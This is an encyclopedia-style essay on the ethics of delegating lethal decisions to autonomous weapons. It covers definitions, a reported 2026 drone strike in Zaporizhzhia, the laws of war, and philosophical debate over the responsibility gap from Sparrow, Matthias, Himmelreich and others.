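# The Ethics of AI in Defence: Positions on Delegating Lethal Decisions to Machines

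## What it means to delegate a lethal decision

The ethics of artificial intelligence in defence is a branch of applied ethics concerned with whether, and on what terms, armed forces may hand decisions about the use of force to machines. Most of the argument is about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. A smaller but growing part is about decision-support systems, software that recommends targets or actions for a person to approve or reject. Supporters of autonomous weapons expect them to react faster than people and to keep working when an enemy jams the radio link, and some think they could obey the laws of war more strictly than frightened soldiers do. Opponents expect them to kill the wrong people and fear that no one will be held responsible. Some also hold that a machine should never decide whether a person dies, however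 accurate it is.

### An attack in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a filling station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48, according to *NYT* (2026), Meduza's summary of reporting in The New York Times. Much of what follows comes from Ukrainian military officials, whose country is a party to the war, and from drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage.

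The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that operators directed the drone toward a particular filling station, and that onboard software took over on the last stretch of the flight and chose a target by itself. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building beside the station and blew up there without reaching a tank.

Four steps lie between the plan and the explosion, and a person or a machine can perform any of them. The first is to *find* a target. In Zaporizhzhia, people did this by picking out a filling station and sending a drone to it. An analyst can also look for targets in aerial photographs, or a program can search the photographs for her. The second step is to *identify* what is there, by eye on a video feed or by matching sensor data to a learned pattern. The third is to *select* this object and no other.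 An operator may do this by marking one vehicle on a screen, and a program may do it by taking the best match in view. The last is to *strike*, which means steering into the target and detonating. Machines have done this for decades in homing missiles, with little moral protest.

In Zaporizhzhia the software identified, selected and tried to strike its target. The headline of Kramer's original report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, suggests that more was delegated than the sequence of events supports, since people had already chosen the filling station. The moral argument is mostly about selection, and how much a person has to decide before leaving it to a machine.

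### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The two most cited definitions of an autonomous weapon both depend on whether the weapon selects its own targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after a person has activated it. The weapon need not use artificial intelligence. Its sensors detect heat, shape, movement, weight or a radar signal, and it fires when what they detect matches a "target profile", a general description of the kind of thing to hit. The person who activates the weapon therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger it, or exactly where and when.

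The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, engages only targets that an operator has selected. It may track targets, rank them, time the shot and home in, so long as the operator keeps the choice of target. The operator may also choose a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a model of tank is too general to count.

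That last distinction makes the Zaporizhzhia drone harder to classify than the headlines suggest. If its operators meant to hit the tanks at this one station and the software merely steered toward them, a US official could plausibly classify it as semi-autonomous, like a homing missile. The ICRC likewise excludes weapons that autonomously lock on to targets a person has already defined. If the software would have dived at any propane tank it detected, including one behind a nearby school, then the operators had chosen only a class of objects and a neighbourhood, and the weapon was autonomous under both definitions. The reports support the second reading because they describe the drone as choosing for itself. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts consider these the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

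A person is *in* the loop if she must approve each attack, *on* the loop if she can watch and override, and *off* the loop if she can do neither after launch. These terms are useful but ambiguous, as an essay in Providence, an American magazine on religion and foreign policy, shows with the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile in service since 1991. A pilot finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and fires. The missile flies to a set volume of air, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and works out how to intercept it. The pilot is outside the loop if "the loop" means the interception, but inside it if it means the decision to attack that aircraft. The essay proposes dropping the terms altogether, partly because they define the machine's task first and fit the human in afterwards. A more modest solution is to keep the terms and specify the loop. Here it is always the decision to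 attack a particular target, so the AMRAAM pilot is in the loop.

On that reading, both definitions take in every weapon whose user is on or off the loop, and the range is wide.

| Weapon | What a person settles beforehand | What sets off the strike | Position of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Where and when to lay it | Weight or contact | Off the loop |
| Missile-defence battery in automatic mode | The area to defend, the profile of a threat, when to switch on | An object whose speed and path fit the profile | On the loop |
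| Drone that hunts by itself | The search area and the kind of target | A match between sensor data and the profile | Off the loop without a radio link; on it if an operator can still abort |
| Air-to-air missile, for comparison | The particular aircraft | The pilot's decision to fire | In the loop, so not autonomous |

A mine belongs in this category because its "profile" is enough weight on a plate. The person who buries it chooses the location, but not who will step on it. The ICRC expressly includes mines, along with certain "loitering" munitions (drones that circle over an area until a target appears) and the automatic guns that protect ships from missiles. Mines also fit the US wording, though the directive exempts them from its rules. Taddeo (2024), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, bases her account on autonomy and the capacity to learn, which a mine lacks.

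The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums use no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wants to keep the existing US terms but update them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, goes further and proposes treating the whole chain from detection to strike as itself a weapon system. It also reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that.

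A broad definition makes it hard to condemn everything it covers. It includes a drone that looks for men in a town, but also a ship's gun that shoots down missiles over open sea, which few people object to. The definition does show what is delegated, however. The ICRC points out that a human always makes the decision to launch. That person decides to attack whatever fits a target profile within some area and period, and the weapon determines what fits and when. How much is delegated depends on how loose the profile is, how large the area, how long the period, and whether people could fit the profile.

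### How far such weapons are in use

Armed forces routinely use weapons that complete attacks by themselves for defence, but their offensive use is fairly new. The ICRC describes present practice, except with mines, as mostly cautious, with weapons usually aimed at missiles, radars and warships, civilians usually absent, and a human operator supervising almost all the systems in real time. It also says armed forces are loosening these limits. This has gone furthest in public view in the war in Ukraine. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, writes that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, but that both sides have deployed drones that recognise targets and guide themselves to them. She thinks hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly be operating within a few years.

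Claims about individual weapons need more caution because they tend to come from the weapons' sellers or targets. Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s forces shoot down Russia’s new AI-powered drone in Donetsk region* reports the Ukrainian military's description of the V2U as a 3.5-kilogram Russian drone that can search for and select its own target. According to *Без оператора і без зв’язку* (Шподарева, 2026), a Ukrainian developer told New Scientist that Ukrainian drones had found and hit targets without an operator in a trial about two years earlier, possibly killing people. Earlier still, a United Nations panel described weapons in Libya as having a "fire, forget and find" capability, a passage that Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* quotes in its case for regulation. Evidence that a weapon has this capability does not confirm that it has killed anyone, and the date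 of the first death caused by such a weapon remains uncertain.

The US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026. In December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on the timetable for setting it up.

### The rules that govern killing in war

Critics and defenders of these weapons appeal to the same few rules, drawn from the law of war and the older tradition of just war theory.

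*Distinction* permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives. A warship is a military objective by its nature. A filling station is a civilian object unless, for instance, an army refuels its trucks there. A program that recognises propane tanks will not necessarily recognise the trucks.

*Proportionality* forbids attacking even a lawful target if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander may bomb a large ammunition depot even though a watchman lives beside it, but may not bring down an occupied block of flats to kill one sniper.

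*Necessity* permits no more force than the military aim needs. If cutting a cable will disable a radar for the whole operation, also bombing the crew's barracks would kill people for no military gain. Lawyers disagree about how far this principle protects enemy soldiers, and in particular about whether an attacker must capture a soldier rather than kill him when capture is safe.

The *moral equality of combatants* is the doctrine that soldiers on both sides have the same rights and duties in fighting, whichever side is just. Under this doctrine, an invading conscript and a defending one may shoot at each other, but neither may shoot a prisoner. Michael Walzer defended the doctrine in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Jeff McMahan rejected it in *Killing in War* (2009), arguing that a soldier with an unjust cause gains no right to kill people who are justly defending themselves.

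Distinction, proportionality and necessity each require a judgement about a particular situation, and an autonomous weapon changes when a person can make that judgement. The ICRC argues that an attack with such a weapon begins at activation, though it acknowledges that lawyers disagree. It reasons that the law imposes its duties on people, and that activation is the last point at which a person can assess anything. If an attack began only when an object triggered the weapon, nobody would be judging whether the attack was lawful at the moment the law requires that judgement.

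Whoever activates an autonomous weapon must therefore be satisfied that every strike it might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, allowing for changes they can reasonably foresee. The V2U drone can reportedly stay in the air for an hour. A truck carrying soldiers at the start of that hour may be carrying wounded by the end, and the wounded are no longer lawful targets, whereas a warship will still be a military object. This is why the ICRC thinks it is difficult, if not impossible, to use autonomous weapons lawfully against people, and much easier to use them lawfully against objects that are military by nature.

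### Blame, law and command

When an attack goes wrong, people ask who is to blame. Philosophers since Aristotle have generally held that a person is to blame for an act only if she had control, meaning she could choose whether to do it, and knew what it would do or was at fault for not knowing. A driver whose brakes fail without warning is not to blame for the crash because she lacked control, but she would be to blame if she had ignored the warning light for a month, because the ignorance or the risk would be her own doing.

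Both conditions are easy to apply to the choice of target in the Zaporizhzhia attack. Whoever chose a filling station in a city controlled that choice and could expect people to be there, so the software does not excuse them if the choice was wrong. The conditions are harder to apply to the drone's collision with the building. No one was steering, according to the published account, and the crew may have had no idea how the drone would behave near walls. Launching an experimental system into a city without knowing this is arguably blameworthy in itself, but the blame is for recklessness, and it weakens as testing improves and failures become rarer and stranger.

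Blame of this kind is *moral responsibility*, which concerns what a person deserves. *Legal responsibility* concerns what a rule lets a court or another state impose. Either can exist without the other, so a state may owe compensation for an accident for which no individual deserves blame. Someone who does deserve blame may still go free, because a war crimes prosecutor has to prove a particular state of mind, and carelessness is often not enough.

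In international criminal law, *command responsibility* makes a superior liable for crimes his subordinates commit if he knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits machines badly because it presupposes a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a drone cannot commit one. A prosecutor would have to charge the commander with his own act of launching the weapon. Officers also use the phrase more loosely, for the custom that a commander answers for whatever happens in his unit. An officer can lose his career under this custom without anyone thinking him wicked, so it offers a way to hold someone accountable when no one is to blame. People in the field disagree about whether it is an adequate substitute for blame.

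### Separate questions, separate objections

Arguments about autonomous weapons often shift between three questions that need separate answers: whether delegating the decision to kill is wrong in itself, who is accountable for a weapon's errors, and what control a person must keep over it.

Who is responsible for a weapon's errors, how much control humans have over it, and whether a machine may choose whom to kill are separate questions. If a general validly accepts responsibility for anything a drone does, someone is answerable for its errors, but the general may still have no control over it, and it may still be wrong for a machine to choose whom to kill. If the drone never errs, there are no errors to answer for, but the objection to a machine making that choice is just as strong. If an operator on the loop has three seconds to veto each strike, accident records and experiments on attention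 can help show whether that is enough time for control, but they have little bearing on whether delegation is wrong in itself. Much of the diplomacy concerns control, under the name "meaningful human control", a phrase that many governments accept but few define the same way.

The objections also divide into in-principle ones, which would hold even against a perfectly reliable weapon, and contingent ones, which depend on how weapons perform or how armies use them. The objection that a drone cannot tell a surrendering soldier from a fighting one is contingent, because a better drone might. The objection that killing by algorithm insults the person killed would, if true, hold in principle. The ICRC's legal case is largely contingent. It rests on opaque software, general target profiles and how quickly a person's legal status changes, although the ICRC doubts that engineering will remove the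 last of these difficulties.

The distinction between contingent and in-principle objections does not settle whether a ban should be temporary or permanent. A contingent objection can support a ban for as long as the defect lasts, which may be a very long time if nobody can foresee fixing it. An in-principle objection may be real but too weak to justify a permanent ban. If a weapon wronged the soldiers it killed by the manner of their death but also spared a hundred civilians, someone would still have to weigh that wrong against the lives saved.

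### From the first papers to the recent books

Bareis and Bächle, in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, trace the idea of self-directed weapons back at least to the 1940s and cybernetics, the early science of control and feedback. The current ethical debate is more recent. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn may act in ways neither their makers nor their users can predict, so no one can fairly be held responsible. He called this the responsibility gap. Weapons were not his main concern, but Robert Sparrow focused on them in "Killer Robots" (2007). In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin took the opposite side in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, which proposed building the laws of war into the machine.

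Governments and campaigners followed within a few years. In November 2012, the Pentagon issued the first version of its directive and Human Rights Watch called for a ban. States began talks in Geneva in 2014. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) still described the ethics of AI and robotics as a whole as a very young field with few well-established issues. He also argued that killing with AI is a problem for ethics only where we do not readily know whether it is permissible.

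Books from the 2020s disagree about what the problem is. Deane-Peter Baker, in *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* (2022), finds the usual arguments for a ban unconvincing. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022), contend that armies have been lowering the standard of human control through everyday practice, with little public debate. Taddeo combines just war theory with the ethics of AI, and asks how defence institutions can use AI well in intelligence and cyber operations as well as in weapons. In *Ethical analysis of AI-based systems for military use*, the opening chapter of the collection *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics and the Future of Warfare* (2024), Reichberg and Syse discuss decision support and delegated decisions together. They look for safeguards in the virtues of designers and soldiers and in rigorous testing.

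Bareis and Bächle hold that ethical debate about autonomous weapons helps to create them, by fixing in the public mind what they are. They also regard weapons completely beyond human control as largely a conceptual possibility. That can be true even though mines, ships' guns and, on the reported facts, the drone in Zaporizhzhia all meet the standard definitions of an autonomous weapon, because a weapon can choose its target within limits that a person has set.

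## Sparrow's surrendering soldiers and the responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that as weapons become more autonomous, it becomes less fair to blame the people who set a weapon's limits for a bad choice of target within those limits. They are the obvious people to blame, and he argues that no one else can take their place. Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, still ranks this among the most popular in-principle arguments against autonomous weapons, though he has been arguing against it since 2017.

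Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. The soldiers pose no immediate threat to anyone. Sparrow stipulates that the aircraft did not malfunction or make a targeting error, that its orders were clear, and that it acted with full knowledge of the situation and the likely consequences. It also had reasons for the bombing, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the attack would frighten other enemy troops.

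These reasons sound human, but Sparrow notes that they could just be an observer's description of a calculation. Programmers might give a weapon goals such as preserving friendly forces and lowering enemy morale, and it might calculate that killing prisoners serves those goals. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when the weapon does it.

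### The argument

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which coined the term, starts from ordinary machines, where the maker passes control to the user through the operating manual. The manual describes what the device will do, so a user who follows it can predict the results and is responsible for them. If a candle burns down the house, its owner is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

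No manual can do this for a machine that changes its own behaviour. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films each stretch of ground, records how hard it was to cross, and later uses those records to steer. The rover then drives into a hole. No operator steered it there, and the programmer can argue that the software was sound and that the rover acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. Systems that learn by trial and error have to make errors to improve, so an error is not necessarily a defect that a better engineer would have removed.

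Matthias thinks society cannot realistically give up such machines and must find some way to deal with the gap. Sparrow draws the opposite conclusion for weapons. His argument runs:

1. An army may use a weapon only if it is normally possible to hold someone justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. Once a weapon is autonomous enough, its programmers are not justly responsible for whom it kills.
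3. Nor is the officer who sends it into battle.
4. Nor is the weapon itself, because nobody can punish it.
5. There are no other plausible candidates.
6. Therefore an army may not use such a weapon.

Sparrow defends the first premise mainly by appeal to respect. If no one will answer for killing an enemy, he says, we treat that enemy like vermin. The dead soldiers' families are also entitled to know who was responsible and why. He adds a practical reason, which is that nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying a culprit. He allows that accidents happen in every war and that sometimes no one is responsible for them, but he objects to weapons that make this normal. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

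The programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent, but they may not have been. They may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army took the risk. More importantly, a weapon that learns can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, whom we do not hold responsible for what their children do once they have left home.

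Armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for the weapons of 2007. But armies want autonomous weapons because they are supposed to choose targets well, so it would be odd to treat their choices as random error, like the scatter of artillery shells. If the weapon really chooses, the commander's orders influence the choice without determining it, and she would be punished for a decision she did not control.

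Sparrow holds that punishing a machine requires that it suffer in a way that could move us to pity. If we punished such a machine and then found it innocent, we would have to feel that we had wronged it. Any machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to die in place of a soldier would still sacrifice a person. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* offers the reply that whether it makes sense to punish a robot depends on why we think it reasonable to punish people. If the purpose is to change behaviour, suffering may not be needed. But punishment without suffering would hardly satisfy the families Sparrow has in mind.

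Requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the responsibility gap for a while, but Sparrow expects the speed of combat and the weakness of radio links to eventually remove people from the decision. He also doubts that approval is a complete answer, since a fighter pilot who fires at an icon because a computer has labelled it hostile is relying on the computer's judgement.

### Child soldiers

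The argument depends on the possibility of making choices without being responsible for them. Sparrow's example is the child soldier, who makes decisions that the officer who sent him does not control, but does not understand their moral significance well enough to deserve punishment. The problem would remain even if children were reliable soldiers. Sparrow remarks that a child assassin might be a surer way to kill a particular person than a bomb dropped from a great height.

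Children therefore fall between mere tools, whose users are responsible for what they do, and adults, who are responsible for themselves. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to enter this middle region and stay there for the foreseeable future. An army could insist on punishing the commander anyway, but that would be unfair to her, and punishing no one would be unfair to the dead. (Taddeo's way out is for people to accept the blame voluntarily in advance.)

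### What a commander controls

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) disputes the claim that the commander lacks control. He starts from a simpler version of the case, in which a drone mistakes the surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets. He grants for the sake of argument that a gap would be a serious problem and that responsibility requires control. Under his strict definition, a commander controls an outcome if she can give an order after which the outcome would follow in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would follow in none of them without that order.

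If a commander orders a reliable drone to bomb a certain compound at noon, she controls the bombing. If she orders it to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, she does not control whether it bombs a particular column, because in similar circumstances it might have bombed another column or nothing at all. She does control what Himmelreich calls a probabilistic outcome, which is that the drone goes out and bombs some targets or none. Since the drone would bomb some targets or none whatever she did, she really controls whether it goes out and exposes people in the region to the risk.

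Himmelreich uses two comparisons to argue that this is enough. In the first, a killer uses a machine that will kill one of his two victims at random. He does not control which one dies, but nobody would excuse him on that ground. In the second, the head of a mountain rescue team knowingly sends rangers into danger to save an injured climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. She may have done nothing wrong, but she has to explain why she took the risk, and she may owe an apology. Himmelreich calls this being *answerable*. The team head would also be blameworthy if she had been negligent or reckless.

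A commander also can't easily plead ignorance, because anyone can foresee that a weapon will sometimes hit the wrong people, and armies test weapons to find out how often. Himmelreich extends this to Sparrow's original case, arguing that the possibility of a machine forming a bad aim is one more risk the commander takes by launching it. This is less convincing, because testers measure the kinds of failure they have thought of, and they may not have thought of a drone concluding by itself that prisoners use too many resources.

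Himmelreich concedes that the commander is responsible only for the risk, not for the bombing of this column. He claims only that control is no obstacle to holding her responsible, and leaves open when she is to blame. Families who ask why their sons died will learn why she launched the drone, but not why it attacked the column. Sparrow thinks it is enough for an artillery officer to answer for the decision to fire. To justify demanding more here, he argues that an autonomous weapon makes its own decisions.

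### Whether the machine decides anything

Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, denies that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. He finds it incoherent to suppose that a weapon makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them. Either the decisions really are the weapon's own, in which case it is a moral agent and can take the blame, or people made them and those people can take the blame.

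Robillard thinks people make an autonomous weapon's decisions. He compares the weapon to a social institution in physical form. When a tax office follows its rules and sends out an unjust bill, it decides nothing beyond what lawmakers and officials decided, and a drone is similar. In a post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017), he concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". He accepts that genuine machine agents would be different, because they would make the world much more morally demanding.

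Susanne Burri, whom Robillard cites for similar views, argues in "What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?" (2017) that a targeting decision is not wrong merely because it comes from a machine. Himmelreich draws on her idea that people may have to answer, and even apologise, for harms that were not their fault.

If Robillard is right, Sparrow loses his reason for treating an autonomous weapon differently from a howitzer. The strongest form of Sparrow's later argument, in *Robots and respect* (2016), also depends on seeing the robot itself as the killer. But child soldiers are a problem for Robillard. They make real decisions for which they are not fully responsible, so it is not always incoherent to combine real decisions with a lack of full responsibility. He could reply that a child has intentions of his own and is developing into a responsible adult, whereas a weapon pursues goals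 that other people gave it.

That reply is plausible for any weapon now in service, but it does not answer Matthias's argument. The Mars rover can drive into a hole without making a genuine decision, and the argument requires only that nobody could have predicted or prevented what it did. Robillard also does not say which of "us" is responsible, and a programmer, a general and a minister might each reasonably hold the others responsible.

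### Weapons that fail at a known rate

Simpson and Müller accept in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015) that children can kill without anyone being fully responsible. They cite the murder of the toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-old boys in 1993, assuming that the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen it. But they think child soldiers are different, because adults armed them. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and made them fight, is responsible for the killings those children carried out, as are his adult lieutenants.

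The point does not depend on Kony's cruelty. Someone who lets a learner driver take a car out alone is negligent, and is responsible if he crashes. Likewise, whoever deploys a weapon that is not competent to choose targets is responsible for its choices. This is a strong reply to Sparrow while the weapon lacks that competence. It weakens as the weapon improves, because a commander whose drone makes fewer mistakes than her soldiers is not much like someone who lends a car to a learner.

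Simpson and Müller give a different account of better weapons, treating them as engineered products. A bridge has to withstand certain loads and weather. If it collapses under conditions it should have withstood, an engineer, an inspector or a user is responsible. If it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is responsible, because the money needed for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the *tolerance level*.

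For some products, only the overall record shows whether they meet an acceptable standard. If the acceptable rate of hallucinations from an antimalarial drug is one in a thousand, one patient who hallucinates after taking it is little evidence that the drug falls short. The company that sells the drug is responsible for the harm and may owe compensation, but it is not to blame if the drug is worth having despite the risk.

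For weapons, this means that public authorities must set and enforce the standard, engineers must build to it, and commanders must use the weapon only within its limits. Anyone who fails to do their part is to blame for the deaths that result. But Simpson and Müller concede that some deaths will be no one's fault. Their example is a weapon that attacks one non-combatant for every hundred combatants. If no better weapon were feasible, using it might be permissible, and the non-combatants' deaths would be tragic but no one would be to blame for them.

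They set two conditions. The risk to enemy civilians must be lower than it would be with an all-human army, and it must be as low as technology allows. An example from the philosopher James Lenman shows why a lower death total is not enough. Suppose 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so we can expect 40 deaths. Halving everyone's risk would mean 20 deaths. Cutting the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, while raising it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million, would mean only 11. Yet the second policy seems worse, because it puts some people in greater danger to protect the rest.

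Simpson and Müller think good autonomous weapons are more like a policy that removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the other half. The army's own soldiers gain more because they are out of danger, but enemy civilians also gain, so they have no reason to object. That follows only if the weapons do not lead the army to fight more often. If a weapon halves the risk to civilians in each attack but is so cheap that the army attacks three times as often, the civilians are worse off. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that such weapons might make war too likely, and they do not claim to have shown that using them is right all things considered.

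Their calculation also concerns civilians, whereas the victims in Sparrow's example are soldiers who have surrendered. A weapon could be better than infantry at sparing civilians but worse at recognising surrender. Surrendering soldiers could object to that weapon on the same grounds used to reject Lenman's second policy, so it would have to pass a separate test for them.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that the tolerance level assumes what is in dispute. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but nobody has settled what it means for a system whose behaviour is hard to predict and depends on many designers and users. They also worry that "as low as technology allows" leaves experts to decide when experts are to blame. They note that courts reviewing medical negligence have moved away from relying only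 on what the profession considers reasonable. Simpson and Müller partly meet this second worry by giving governments the job of regulation, but a government that lacks its own expertise may end up taking the manufacturer's word.

### Collective responsibility

The accounts of Himmelreich and of Simpson and Müller still allow for cases in which everyone acted properly and people were wrongly killed. In "Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?" (2021), Isaac Taylor argues that a group can be responsible even when none of its members is, and considers the armed forces and the arms industry as candidates. A procurement board, for instance, might vote separately on whether a weapon is safe, affordable and necessary. If a different majority votes yes each time, the board can approve a weapon that no member thought passed all three tests, so the decision belongs more to the board than to any of its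 members.

Holding the army responsible as a group covers cases where no individual can be blamed, but it is hard to punish an army without punishing taxpayers or soldiers who had no part in the wrong. Some philosophers also doubt that groups can be responsible. Himmelreich lists groups alongside autonomous weapons as plausible examples of agents that act without being responsible. If groups cannot be responsible, blaming the army for what the drone did shifts the responsibility gap from the drone to the army without closing it.

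Seumas Miller (2025) avoids this difficulty by treating collective responsibility as responsibility that individuals hold jointly. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. A drone crew films the man from several angles, its analysts conclude that he is burying one, the commander gives the order and the operator fires. They share the aim of killing the man only if he is laying a bomb, and each depends on the others to achieve it. Each is therefore responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the death.

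Miller thinks armies can close gaps by redesigning these roles. If a rule requires the analyst to judge the target independently of the software, and the operator to hold fire when an attack would be unlawful, whoever takes those jobs acquires duties that may not have existed before. A prosecutor or disciplinary board can then ask whether they fulfilled those duties. Miller would also allow criminal liability for whole units, with heavier punishment for commanders than for subordinates. Designers and manufacturers who knew that a weapon was unpredictable would share the moral responsibility.

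Miller concedes that there may be a legal gap until institutions change, and he would prohibit weapons that no one can override after launch. His scheme therefore applies mainly to weapons with a person in or on the loop. Even then, the operator may be physically able to stop the weapon but have no time to judge whether she should. In Miller's example, a single attacker approaches while civilians are close by. He regards this as a moral dilemma and holds the commanders who decided to deploy the weapon responsible.

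Joint responsibility of this kind also requires a shared aim. The analyst and the operator share one, but an engineer who wrote image-recognition software for several customers five years earlier may not. And if everyone carries out a well-designed role properly and the weapon still fails, it is unclear what any of them should have done differently.

### Whether a gap would be bad

Another response is to accept that gaps exist and ask what is wrong with them. Peter Königs, in "Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps" (2022), challenges those who worry about gaps to say more precisely when they occur and why they matter. He rejects both the fear that gaps will have bad consequences and Sparrow's claim that just war requires a responsible person for each killing.

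A comparison makes his scepticism easier to share. Suppose one army wrongly kills twenty people a year and someone is responsible for each death, while another wrongly kills two and no one is responsible. It would be hard to tell the eighteen people spared by the second army that it should have fought like the first. Sparrow could answer that the second army will come to kill more people wrongly, because commanders who never face blame have less reason to be careful. That is a serious concern, but it makes the objection depend partly on a prediction about how armies behave, and an army might keep its officers careful by other means.

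In "Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap" (2016), John Danaher warned that people want to punish someone when a robot does harm, and may pick a scapegoat if no one deserves punishment. But in "Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps" (2022), he argues that some gaps are welcome, because letting a machine make a tragic choice, one in which every option wrongs someone, can spare a person a heavy burden.

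Some wartime decisions fit this description, such as which of two besieged towns to relieve first. The bombing of Sparrow's column does not, because the aircraft could have left the soldiers alone and no one would have suffered a comparable wrong. Danaher's argument may therefore justify some responsibility gaps in military medicine or logistics without justifying the one in Sparrow's case.

### Four kinds of gap

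So far, "responsible" has mostly meant "to blame". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that this meaning is too narrow, and that artificial intelligence can create four different responsibility gaps.

A *culpability gap*, the kind Matthias and Sparrow describe, exists when no one deserves blame for a wrong. A *moral accountability gap* exists when the people involved cannot explain to others, or even to themselves, why the system did what it did. A *public accountability gap* exists when officials cannot explain it to a parliament, a court or the citizens, perhaps because a private contractor wrote the software and will not disclose how it works. An *active responsibility gap* exists when people who design or use a system do not see that they have a duty to prevent future harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. In a military example, personnel know that they must use a new weapon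 lawfully but misuse it because they were poorly trained or cannot resist pressure from superiors.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one gap may do nothing to close the others. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argues that in most cases criminal law would hold neither commanders nor programmers responsible, since programmers might neither intend nor foresee what the weapon does. One response is to compensate victims without requiring proof of fault. Suppose a defence ministry pays a fixed sum to the family of anyone its drones wrongly kill. The families benefit because they no longer have to win a court case. But they may never learn why the drone attacked, parliament may never see the software, and the ministry may stop looking for culprits because it has already paid. A rich ministry may also find it cheaper to keep paying than to fix the drone.

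Specialists might spend a year reconstructing exactly how the software reached its decision. That would give the families an answer of sorts, but no one would be to blame if nobody could have predicted the decision. Punishing the operator nearest to a failure of the whole system supplies a culprit, but it lets everyone else stop asking what caused the failure.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think some culpability gaps are unavoidable and even acceptable, but that training can close others. A commander who understands that a weapon is unpredictable, knows her duties and deploys it anyway can be to blame for the civilians it kills, even if nobody can explain how its software works.

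### One mistaken strike

Suppose an army sends a drone to patrol a valley and attack enemy infantry. Enemy jamming cuts the radio link, so no one can call the drone back. Civilians left the valley months ago. The commander knows that in tests, one in 400 of the drone's attacks hit someone it should have spared, a better record than the army's own infantry has. Nine enemy soldiers come out of a wood to surrender, carrying a wounded man on poles. The software classifies the poles as weapons, and the drone kills them all. An inquiry finds that the engineers met the specification, the regulator tested the drone properly and the commander stayed within its permitted limits.

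| Position | Who answers, and for what | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | No individual; society took the risk by adopting the technology | How law and morality should adapt |
| Sparrow | The commander, if the drone is merely inaccurate, like artillery; no one fairly, if it really chose, so the army should not have used it | How to tell inaccuracy from choice |
| Himmelreich | The commander, for exposing people in the valley to a known risk | Whether she is to blame, and why these nine died |
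| Robillard and Burri | The people behind the drone, for what they used it to do | How to divide responsibility among them |
| Simpson and Müller | Perhaps the army, for compensation; no one is to blame if the drone was as safe as technology allowed | Whether it was safe enough for surrendering soldiers |
| Taylor | The army and the manufacturer as organisations, for the deaths | How to punish them fairly |
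| Miller | Those who jointly chose to deploy a weapon no one could override, for the foreseeable results | The share of people with no common aim, such as distant engineers |
| Königs and Danaher | Possibly no one, which is not in itself a reason to reject the drone | What the army owes the families |

Small changes to the facts shift these answers considerably. If the commander had heard over the radio that the platoon meant to surrender and launched the drone anyway, almost everyone in the table could blame her, as they could blame an officer who shells a position after seeing a white flag.

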